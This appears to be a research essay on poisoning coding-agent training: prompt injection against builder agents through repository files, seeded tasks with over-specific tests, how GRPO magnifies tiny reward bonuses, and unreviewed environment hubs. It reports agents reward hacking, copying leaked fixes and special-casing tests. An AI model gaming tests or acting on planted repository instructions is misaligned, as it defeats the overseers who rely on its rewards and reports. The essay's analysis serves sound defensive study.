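The builder agent must read a project's files to install the project. The SWE-rebench V2 prompt directs it to the README, the contributor guide, the build files and the configuration of automated checks, and instructs it to prefer documented commands to its own guesses. This is sensible advice if the project is honest. In OpenSWE, the agents that build the container and write the grading script may act on another model's summary of an outsider's words.

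*RepoGuardBench* lists READMEs, issues, code comments and test logs among the places where an outsider can plant instructions for an agent. Several experiments have measured how often agents in everyday use follow these instructions.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, with malicious issues. About 66.5% of the issues got past every safeguard. Nearly all the refusals came from the underlying models rather than the software around them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the GPT models about blocking dangerous actions. The benchmark includes altered versions of its attacks, so the percentage covers fewer distinct attacks than issues.

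Yang and colleagues' poisoned repositories succeeded more than 60% of the time. Their attack method tested a disguise on the target agent, analysed why the agent had noticed it and tried again, for about five to eight attempts per repository. Against one of the agents, a single attempt in a random place succeeded only 2.9% of the time at stealing data and never at destroying files. An outsider usually can't test attacks on a company's private builder agent. But Badertdinov and colleagues have published their builder's prompt, and the model behind it is freely available, so someone could test attacks on a close copy.

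The CIPR benchmark in *Beyond the Payload* has the most relevant results for builders because it compares different kinds of work. The researchers took 20 real repositories and planted code that would send a secret to a test server if the agent ran it. In 1,920 runs of the Codex agent with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% when asked to install the project, and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. An agent fixing a bug reads and edits selected files, while an agent running tests tends to run the test files without examining them.

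A builder agent routinely installs projects and runs their tests. The researchers also added security rules to the agent's instructions. The agent then warned users more often, but the rules did not reliably reduce the attack's success, often because the warning came after the code had run.

These experiments tested agents in use, not builder agents. A builder is supposed to run a stranger's code, preferably in a container with nothing worth stealing, so a successful data theft in CIPR does not correspond to a poisoned environment. The important question for poisoning is whether text in a repository can make the builder write a different grader, such as one that runs only some of the tests, and none of these studies measured that. *CodeIPI*, a test in the UK government's collection of AI evaluations, pairs an ordinary bug fix with a planted instruction and scores both the repair and the agent's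 resistance. A similar test in which the agent builds an environment instead of fixing a bug would answer the question more directly.

A project owner may not need to mislead the builder, since a builder that follows instructions will run the owner's tests. Misleading it would be more useful in SWE-Universe or OpenSWE, where the builder can write its own tests, or to a contributor who can edit the documentation but not the tests. In JD.com's pipeline, agents save successful build methods in a library for reuse on other projects, and people step in only when a build fails. A bad method saved from one repository could conceivably spread to others, although nobody has reported this happening.

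### What makes the attack difficult

The Python figures from SWE-rebench V2 suggest that the busier repositories supply the great majority of candidate tasks, and many of those projects have several maintainers, years of history and tests written by many people. A new repository with one author would be competing for a small part of the training set. The figures don't show how large a part an attack would need.

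The attacker also can't choose which tasks pass the filters. SWE-rebench V2 kept about one in 18 candidate tasks and one in six repositories. A repository's owner can improve those odds, because many failures come from missing system libraries, incompatible versions and private software sources, which a small project designed to install easily can avoid. A developer must then select the collection, and the task must be neither too easy nor too hard for a model that may not exist yet. Owners can search the open collections for their own repository, but they can't see what a developer selects privately.

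Timing also matters, because SWE-Universe drew on pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and anything seeded later could only enter through another collection. Badertdinov and colleagues take their data from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. Nakibly and Babo report that in August 2026 this log contained only about 2% of the issues they had collected directly from GitHub. A pipeline that relies on the log now would miss most newly seeded issues, though one that queries GitHub directly, as OpenSWE's did, would not.

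Finally, a seeded project leaves evidence. The issue, the repair and the tests are public, as are their dates and the accounts behind them. An investigator could notice that the same few accounts reported every problem, approved every change and supplied most of the stars. If the owner deleted the repository, GH Archive might still have a record of the activity, but not the code. The developer's container would have the code if someone had kept it, but someone would also need a reason to look there.

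## How can a test reward a behaviour that nobody at the lab chose?

If a seeded task gets through every filter and its tests require more than the issue asks for, training rewards the model for meeting the extra requirement as well as for making the repair. How strongly it does so depends on how the training method compares attempts.

### The arithmetic of eight attempts

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has become the de facto algorithm for training against automatic checkers. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method gives each attempt an "advantage", which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group. For attempt i with reward rᵢ,

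Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the text of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of one with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage gives a larger push, within a limit that keeps any one update small.

In a harmless, invented example, a backup program crashes when another program has locked a file. According to the issue, the program should skip the locked file and note this in its log, the running record of what it has done. A programmer could write the note as a sentence or as labelled fields, such as `file=report.txt status=skipped`. The issue doesn't specify a format, but the project's tests accept only labelled fields.

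The model makes eight attempts. Six correctly skip the locked file, but only two of these use labelled fields, while the other four write a sentence. The remaining two attempts still crash. The two attempts with labelled fields pass the test and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so the passing attempts have an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training therefore discourages the four good repairs as much as the two attempts that still crash.

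| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts at a task when all of them pass or all of them fail, and this happens often. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on R2E-Gym, a public collection of Python tasks, with eight attempts per task. Early in training, 35.0% of the attempts were in groups that all failed and 16.6% were in groups that all passed. The total, 51.6%, is 36 times the share expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Most tasks seem to be either easy or hopeless for a given model.

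Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, and Liu and colleagues do it in their R2E-Gym training. The two passing attempts above would then get +0.75 and the rest −0.25. Dropping the division slightly weakens the push toward rare behaviours. A lone success in eight gets 1.75 times the advantage of a success in a group where half pass, compared with 2.65 times when the division is kept.

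Developers can also add rewards that don't come from the tests. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), attempts that all pass can still earn different rewards because of their length or how they ended. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model itself compare attempts that got the same test result, so it can learn even from a group that failed entirely. The model sees the gold patch while it judges. The method doesn't reward similarity to that patch, but if a hostile author wrote it, the model might still favour failed attempts that resemble it.

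### What the model never tries

A task can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. If the model uses labelled fields in 1% of its attempts at a task, a group of eight attempts will include at least one such attempt only about 8% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance falls to about 0.8%. Larger groups are more likely to include rare behaviours. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, enough to include a 1% behaviour about 47% of the time.

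In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on short Python problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The wrong programs that passed reached their usual share of attempts within the first few steps and did not become more common over 400 steps. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught the models new ways to exploit the tests, although Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

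Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning ever teaches new abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) explains that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many tries, which suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that rewards amplify behaviours the model could already produce but rarely did, and that they can produce behaviours beyond these when the model also gets search, interaction or new information.

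Coding agents get new information as they work, because they read files and error messages. A model that never uses labelled fields by default may use them after opening a file that does, and the owner of a repository writes its files. An outsider could therefore reinforce behaviour that the model wouldn't show unprompted. Guo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can also magnify harmful behaviour that a safety-trained model seldom shows, so rarity offers little protection.

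### Accepting too much and accepting too little

A permissive test accepts wrong solutions as well as right ones. Liu and colleagues found one in a task from Pillow, an image library. According to the issue, inverting a black-and-white image caused an error, and the function should have flipped every pixel. The test called the function but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward.

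An over-specific test, such as the log test, requires details that the task didn't specify. It may reject good work, and it rewards only one way of doing the job.

An author who wants to train in a particular behaviour can do so more effectively with an over-specific test than with a permissive one. Training moves the model toward a behaviour when attempts that show it pass more often than attempts that don't. Suppose the backup program had a permissive test that checked only for crashes. The six good repairs would pass, and so might a seventh attempt that stopped the crash but wrote nothing in the log. All seven would then get +0.38. Training wouldn't discourage the bad repair, but it wouldn't favour it over the good ones either. Under the log test, every attempt with labelled fields passed and all the others failed.

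The over-specific test is also harder for a reviewer to spot, because the patches it rewards are correct. Someone who read only the patches would see two competent repairs with tidy logs.

A permissive test can strongly reward a shortcut when the proper repair is very hard. If seven honest attempts fail and one shortcut passes, the shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65. But the test's author depends on which shortcut the model happens to find, and a more capable model may solve the task properly.

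The evidence on how much permissive tests affect a model is mixed. In Zhang's main experiment, permissive tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but a model trained with them finished only 0.20 points behind one trained with a far larger set of tests when both were given new problems. Liu and colleagues found a bigger effect on whole-repository tasks. They trained one model with the original tests and another with strengthened tests, using the same 4,889 tasks. The model trained with strengthened tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests had reached at most 55.5% by step 350. Repository tasks may leave more room for partial repairs, which could explain the bigger effect. Both studies measured general skill, which a careful attacker would want to leave intact.

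### Over-specific tests in honest projects

Ordinary programmers often write tests that are too specific. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes tests from merged pull requests that check for an exact error message, the name of a private helper function (one meant only for use inside the project) or the precise form of a returned value. An agent that fixes the bug in another way fails these tests. The before-and-after check does not catch them.

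The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500 in the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve over 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138, checked for functions that the description never mentioned in 18.8%, and had other faults in 5.1%.

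In one example, from the Python code checker pylint, the original programmer had added a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. The description doesn't mention the name, so a valid solution whose helper has a different name fails before any test of its behaviour begins. In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the task describes only one of the three issues that the original pull request fixed, but the tests check all three.

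OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so 59.4% overstates the rate for the benchmark as a whole. Even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, far more scrutiny than most scraped training tasks receive.

Liu and colleagues had a model write alternative patches for each of 17,861 training tasks that had passed the before-and-after check, and run the real grader on them. The model classed 17.6% of the tasks as over-specific, because a correct but different patch got no reward, and 30.0% as permissive. Among tasks from SWE-rebench V2, the over-specific share was 23%. These rates depend on the model's judgment of which patches were correct, but the rewards came from running the tests. In one task, a command-line tool's help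 text omitted an option. A patch that added the option scored zero because the test also required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another benchmark, explains that programmers write these tests to validate one specific change, not to set a standard for every possible solution. This helps a hostile author avoid suspicion, because someone who came across the backup program's log test would probably take it for the usual carelessness.

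Prime Intellect regards the rejection of correct work as pure noise in training. That seems fair for honest projects, because their arbitrary requirements mostly differ. One project's tests require one error message and the next project's require another, so there is little for the model to learn overall. The rejections would no longer be noise if many tasks had the same arbitrary requirement. Similarly, Zhang argues that random grading errors in permissive tests average out over training, but an error that recurs on every attempt does not.

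### A general habit or one project's convention

From the two passing attempts on the backup program, the model might learn to use labelled fields in this program, to use them everywhere, or to copy whatever the surrounding code does. The formula doesn't determine which of these it learns. That depends largely on where the model could have found out about the format.

| Where the model can find the required format | What the passing attempts have in common | What the model probably learns |
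| --- | --- | --- |
| In the issue | They followed the instruction | To follow instructions about format |
| In neighbouring code | They matched the project's style | To look for a project's style and copy it |
| Nowhere, and only one project requires it | They happened to use labelled fields | Mainly that project's convention |
| Nowhere, and many unrelated projects require it | They happened to use labelled fields | A general preference for labelled fields |

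These are inferences from how the method works. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang measured whether an arbitrary detail in the tests spread to unrelated projects.

If the issue states the format, nearly every attempt will probably comply, so the format will make little difference to which attempts pass. Training then does little to strengthen the model's habit of using that format unprompted. Pipelines like KwaiKAT's have this modest advantage because they write the task description partly from the tests. Liu and colleagues also had a model rewrite 1,233 issues to include what the tests required, but only where the requirement was legitimate behaviour that users would see. When a test required the original author's implementation, they discarded the task, because rewriting the issue would have turned a request to fix a bug into a request to reproduce someone's code.

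A good programmer would look at neighbouring code. OpenAI notes that such code and a project's conventions often resolve an ambiguous request. A model that passed the log test by checking the code nearby would have learned something useful, and it would write log messages as sentences if the project's existing logs were written that way.

A model may also have memorized the answer. One SWE-bench Verified task comes from Django, a tool for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes while working on the task. A model is unlikely to have memorized such details about an outsider's new project.

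If the format appears nowhere, the other training tasks determine how far the habit spreads. A model that always used labelled fields would lose rewards on projects whose tests require sentences, so it would do better to tell the projects apart. But if the other tests ignore the log, they don't penalise the habit, and it goes uncorrected. The behaviours that are easiest to change across all projects may therefore be the ones that hardly any tests check.

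A single project would have trouble teaching a model such a behaviour. In the OpenSWE collection that Fu and colleagues built, an average project supplies about 0.008% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 2% that Guo and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that needless edits come from a pattern shared by many tasks.

A learned behaviour may also fade once training stops using the task that taught it. Liu and colleagues stop using a task once all eight attempts pass. When they retested their smaller model on such tasks, its average reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500, while that of a model about twice the size hardly changed. However, they measured the ability to solve the tasks, and a stylistic habit that doesn't reduce the reward might last longer.

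### What the finished files don't show

Gui explains that the tests run on the final state of the repository or on the proposed patch. The log test can check which line the program writes, but not whether the agent read the documentation, tried another approach first or tested its work before submitting. Two attempts that leave identical files get the same reward. An outsider who wanted agents to stop checking their own work could not write a test that directly rewarded skipping those checks.

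Training can still strengthen such habits by accident. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage, and *CUA-SWE* (2026) does the same for everything an agent writes in a coding session. If the attempt passes, training therefore also rewards any useless or harmful steps in it. Liu and colleagues saw this with malformed commands. Their harness responded to these commands with a hint and let the model continue, so when the attempt succeeded, training rewarded the malformed command too. Performance in that run had collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. To exploit this, an outsider would need tasks on which the unwanted step and a passing patch regularly occur together, which is much harder to arrange than a test for labelled fields.

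The behaviour a test can reward also depends on where the test runs. Prime Intellect currently runs tests in the same container where the agent worked, but plans to separate the two. In a shared container, a test could check temporary files or changed settings that the agent left outside the project. If the developer moves only the patch to a clean container, the test can no longer check them.

Some developers now grade the work itself. Dong and colleagues use a second model to inspect each group of attempts and rank the ones that passed by qualities such as keeping changes small and following the project's conventions, with more credit going to those ranked higher. This adds a judgment that the outsider didn't write, but the four good repairs that logged a sentence would still count as failures because only attempts that passed are ranked.

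## How often do scraped tasks already reward wrong fixes?

Programmers write permissive and over-specific tests without malice, and the pipelines let many of them through. The rate matters for seeding because it shows how much wrong reward already reaches training unnoticed. It also affects what a reviewer can conclude from a suspicious task. If one reward in twenty goes to a wrong patch by accident, a test that rewards bad code is weak evidence of an attacker.

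Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, made the most detailed measurements so far. Rajan checked for wrong patches that pass, but not for correct patches that fail. The paper's third version, from November 2026, keeps the second version's corrections to some of the original figures.

### Running a patch beside the original fix

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and dropped one whose gold patch didn't work in the test setup. The remaining 49 come from two Python projects, Astropy and Django. A language model acted as the attacker and could read the issue, the tests it had to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. For each task, it wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches that the model rated as likely to work.

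A patch that passes the tests may still be wrong, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the gold patch. A program first checked whether the two made the same changes, ignoring spacing and comments. If they didn't, a second model wrote a short script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs and marked which ones the issue described. Rajan ran the script on both versions. A task counts as "hackable" if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch.

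Suppose the date library's test used 29 February 2024. A patch that handled that leap day but no other would pass. A script that also tried 29 February 2028 would show the error, because the gold patch would return a date and the other patch would crash.

The comparison was necessary because, when Rajan hid the gold patch from the attacker, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches still matched it. The attacker had labelled one of those 28 a "minimal true fix".

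Claude Sonnet 4 got a differing patch past the tests on 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests hadn't changed, so a rate like this depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, and it will probably keep rising as models improve.

A different result can still be correct, however. Counting only inputs described in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches found clear hacks on 8 tasks, or 16.3%. One of these patches checked which test was running and changed the program's behaviour only during that test. A model in training also doesn't see the gold patch. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0% of the tasks, or 10.2% counting only inputs described in the issue.

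Rajan also checked how 134 public submissions to SWE-bench had done on these tasks. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap exists because some tasks are easier to pass by any means. A modest effect remained after Rajan pooled three attack runs and allowed for this (p = 0.014).

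Tasks can still reward wrong fixes after careful maintenance. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a harder benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and found hacks for 23. One task called for a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, but the passing patch blocked only the two arguments in the tests.

### Wrong fixes in released training data

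These attacks show what the tests permit, but models in training aren't usually told to cheat. Rajan therefore ran the same comparison on test-passing patches from models that were trying to solve tasks.

| Source of the passing patches | Patches compared | Differed from the gold patch on a case in the issue | Judged wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
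| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | Not reported | 9 (2.3%) |
| DeepSWE benchmark, top five models | 1,344 | 542 (40.3%) | 12 (0.9%) |

SWE-smith created its tasks by putting bugs into working projects, and it released 5,016 successful attempts used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. R2E-Gym took its tasks from real changes in a project's history. In both cases, Rajan compared only patches whose text differed from the gold patch, so the share of wrong fixes among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower.

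A reviewing model classified 91 of the 169 differences in SWE-smith as harmless, usually because of formatting or ordering. It classified 18 as unclear and the other 60 as wrong fixes. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. A second model, without access to the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and flagged 32 more. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

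Some of the wrong fixes weaken security. In one SWE-smith patch, the endpoint that issues OAuth tokens no longer checks that requests use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, or an accepted signature method. These tokens let one program use a person's account on another service without the password. The tests passed, presumably because none of them included an unencrypted request. In R2E-Gym, one patch makes the code send a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the site's owner has turned that off. Cookies often keep users logged in, so sending them too widely can expose accounts. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted either error.

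Open-SWE-Traces, which NVIDIA released in October 2026, is the most relevant of these collections because it contains attempts at tasks from SWE-rebench V2, one of the three pipelines described earlier. Seven of the nine wrong fixes were incomplete or broke something else. For the other two, the tests checked only unrelated work that the original programmer had included in the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward.

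The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a task from PlasmaPy, a physics library. The issue is that the library can't start without an optional package, but the tests check physics calculations. Another task requires a message to include the original programmer's spelling mistake.

The 2.3% is a minimum, because only two brief scripts tested each patch and the strict review left out eight patches that only one of two screening models had flagged as wrong. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%. The rate also depends heavily on the standard of proof. Rajan reports that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined, compared with 0.9% in Rajan's own sample. The two audits used different models, attempts and rules, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only after an observed difference and three verdicts from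 models.

No person labelled any of the cases behind Rajan's training-data figures, which is their main weakness. Claude models wrote both the scripts and the reviews, so they may make the same mistakes, which their agreement wouldn't reveal. The SWE-smith sample also covers only 12 of 123 repositories, and Rajan did not choose those 12 at random.

Zhang did use rules that people had settled, but on much smaller tasks. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed a larger set of tests, 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set. An audit that treated every failed extra test as a wrong fix would have roughly doubled the measured error rate.

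### Model-written repairs

A developer who finds a permissive test could ask a model to write a stricter one. Rajan tried this on 11 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran each new test on the gold patch, the task's reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation. A training task with such a test would not reward the correct fix.

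Rajan discarded those tests and asked a model to judge whether the remaining ones would block the bad patches. Of the 42 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 16 (38%) were wrong because the new test passed on both the gold patch and the bad patch. In an earlier run that didn't discard the faulty tests, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of the audit relied on such verdicts when it reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

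Repairs work much better when each test is run to decide whether to keep it. Rajan then examined the rest of the SWE-smith attempts, which brought the number of wrong fixes to 324, and obtained working tests for 290 of them. Rajan also obtained working tests for all nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces, and the entire Open-SWE-Traces audit cost $2.51.

### Rewards for finding the published fix

A model can also earn a reward for a correct patch without solving the task itself. The fix for a scraped task is already public, and in solution leakage the agent finds and copies it. *One to More, More to One* (2026) distinguishes this from test tampering, which lets an incorrect patch pass.

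Xiaomi's report on its own models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes an agent that was supposed to repair an old version of pytest, a testing tool. The agent installed a later release and read its code to look for the fix. The answer may also be on the agent's own disk. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) notes that the official SWE-bench containers had left the fixes in the project history. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model copied the missing code from a folder left over from building the project.

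The Qwen team measured how often this happens in training after removing later history and, where possible, network access from the environments.

| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Searched the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Looked for information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
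| Retrieved the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |

By these figures, about one in twenty rewarded attempts involved a retrieved solution. Agents searched the history far more often, but this apparently didn't help, perhaps because the useful history was gone or because agents search more often when a task is hard.

Leakage can become much worse as training continues. The Qwen team trained one version of a model without penalising these shortcuts and tested it on three SWE-bench variants. It passed without a flagged shortcut in 40.22% of attempts and with one in 28.57%, so about four passes in ten were suspect. Late in training, passes without a flagged shortcut fell sharply, even though the test results could still look good. Penalising the shortcuts reduced the suspect passes to 0.56%.

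In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found leaks in tasks from two of the pipelines described earlier. Agents fetched the repository or the original change in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions, and 11 of 19 full rewards on SWE-rebench V2 came from network fetches. These samples are small, but they clearly show that agents could exploit the leaks.

Developers' own checks may miss many leaks. Xiaomi had an agent search its environments for leaks until it could find no more, and the company reports that less than 2% of training attempts involved confirmed cheating. Yet Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks still had the solution on the project's main branch, although these may not be the tasks Xiaomi screened.

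Tests of finished models show higher rates, partly because the models often have network access. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the project history and most of the web.

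Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models in *Shortcutting the Fix*. On tasks from existing projects, with network access, the worst model passed with the help of a shortcut in 72.1% of its attempts. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are original, no model passed this way in more than 7.7% of its attempts, although all three tried a shortcut in over half of theirs. Human reviewers of a sample from one model agreed with the automatic judges 87.8% of the time on whether it had tried a shortcut.

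Gui's sealed environment contained no answers, but on 18 of the 20 tasks at least one of the eight models searched for one anyway. Some looked for deleted data in the project's version-control files. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately for comparison, had only one flagged search. It was on a task about a build failure, where looking through installed packages was probably legitimate.

That is hard to reconcile with Jain's result for the same model. Blocked access can't fully explain the difference, because Gui also counted failed attempts. The instructions may matter, since Jain saw more of these attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Gui's explanation is that models learned to search while training in leaky environments. This fits the Qwen team's observations, but Gui didn't train a model to test it.

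A reward only strengthens what the model tries, but leakage could also help an outsider get around this limit. An agent that finds and copies the gold patch may produce code it would never have written otherwise, and training then rewards that code. If the outsider wrote the patch, the model would be learning the outsider's code almost word for word, as in imitation learning. No study appears to have tested this.

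### Careless errors and planted ones

None of these studies checked for hostile authors, so their rates can't separate deliberate errors from careless ones. They do show that developers released and trained on collections that rewarded some wrong code, including code that weakened security. A single planted error of the same kind would probably have gone unnoticed too.

Rajan's method would also miss some planted errors, because it treats the gold patch as correct and can't establish whether its author was honest. In the backup program whose tests accept only labelled fields, every passing attempt could behave like the gold patch, so the comparison would find nothing wrong. If a hostile author's gold patch were unsafe, a repair test that required safe behaviour would fail on it, and the repair process would discard the test as faulty. The method is still useful for finding an honest programmer's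 omissions.

The error rates also don't show how the errors affect a model trained on these tasks. Rajan makes no claim about this. Zhang set out to answer the question but measured only general skill. Xiaomi's report comes closer, finding that its models increasingly hid errors and loosened the checks on incoming data in order to pass when they trained on test results alone. Models that also had a second model grading their work tended to write smaller, more precise patches. But Xiaomi gives no figures for these habits and didn't compare sound tests with faulty ones, so the effect of faulty tests remains unmeasured.

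## How do open environment hubs work, and who checks what is uploaded?

An outsider who uploads a finished environment to a hub only needs a developer to install it, and doesn't have to rely on anyone's pipeline to collect a project.

Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub in August 2025. Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a similar project called OpenEnv that October. In March 2026, Harbor, a tool for running agents on tasks in containers, gained a registry open to any user.

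### Three ways to publish an environment

When Prime Intellect launched its hub, it complained in *Environments Hub* (2025) that startups were building environments to sell exclusively to a few large AI companies. It expected open models to fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. More than 30 researchers and companies contributed during a private test, and then anyone could upload environments.

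An environment on this hub is a Python package, a bundle of code that other people can install with one command. According to *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), Prime Intellect's report on one of its own models, the package contains a list of tasks, code that runs an attempt, and a "rubric" of one or more reward functions. A reward function receives the task, the model's output, the correct answer and a record of the attempt, and returns a number. The rubric combines these numbers using weights that the environment's author sets.

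An OpenEnv environment is a container that exchanges messages with the trainer's software over HTTP, the protocol that web pages use. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* includes a command for publishing an environment to Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications, or to another container registry. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* page lists 11 organisations on the committee that now governs the project, including Meta's PyTorch group, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Prime Intellect. The committee coordinates technical decisions and releases, but its listed duties don't include reviewing what people publish under their own accounts.

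A Harbor task is a folder with an instruction, a settings file, a recipe for the container and a test script that writes the reward to a file. Harbor adapted this format from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, where a program outside the task read the test output and decided whether the attempt had passed. Harbor dropped that program because it awkwardly tied each task to the benchmark's code. As a result, the task's author now also controls how test results are turned into a reward.

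| | Environments Hub | OpenEnv | Harbor registry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people upload | A Python package | A container | A folder of task files |
| Who can publish | Anyone with a Prime Intellect account | Anyone with a Hugging Face account | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| What computes the reward | Reward functions in the package | Code in the container | The task's test script |
| Check before use | The hub builds and installs the package and runs its tests | Users can try the environment out | None in the publishing guide |

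### What the uploader controls

A reward function on the Environments Hub receives the agent's whole attempt, not just the finished files that the tests in a scraped task receive. An uploader could therefore directly reward an agent for skipping its own checks, though such a function would look strange to anyone who read it.

The reward also doesn't have to be 0 or 1, so an author can add a small bonus to an honest score. Suppose all eight attempts at the backup task succeed and earn 1, and two of them earn an extra 0.01 for using labelled fields. Under the GRPO formula, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same as if the six had failed. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so a reviewer who ignored a reward term because its weight was small could badly misjudge its effect. Senghaas and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide,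 so in their training the same bonus would give advantages of only +0.0075 and −0.0025.

The package also runs on the user's machines. In Prime Intellect's training software, the agent's commands run in an isolated container, but the program that coordinates training loads the environment package directly. Some environments legitimately need passwords for outside services, and a hostile package could steal those passwords. Users would probably notice such a theft sooner than a slanted reward.

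Some newer designs give the agent less opportunity to interfere with its grader. Harbor's *News* page announces an option to run the tests in a separate container, and *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes basing rewards on evidence that the agent cannot write. Neither design prevents a hostile author from writing a grader that gives misleading scores.

### How many environments has anyone reviewed?

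By late October 2025, people had contributed more than 400 environments through Prime Intellect's bounties and its residency programme for researchers. The company's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports more than 80 reviewed implementations, or about one in five.

The smaller bounties, of $100 to $500, were open to anyone and intended for first-time builders. Builders had to apply for harder jobs, which paid from $1,000 to more than $5,000. Anyone rebuilding an established benchmark had to reproduce the known scores of several models, which is a good way to catch a faulty copy but wouldn't necessarily reveal an extra reward term that left those scores unchanged.

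Prime Intellect also invited companies to sponsor environments built around their own tools. This is legitimate, but a model trained on many such environments might come to favour the sponsors' tools over equally good ones. An attacker might want the same kind of shift, which needs no trigger to appear, and would have an innocent explanation for an environment that rewarded it.

The hub has grown quickly since then. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) reported more than 1,000 environments by over 250 creators in February 2026, with more than 100,000 downloads. The company's web page *Own Your Intelligence* now advertises more than 2,500 community environments. Neither source updates the number of environments reviewed. It has presumably risen, but if it were still 80, reviewers would have covered about 3% of the current total.

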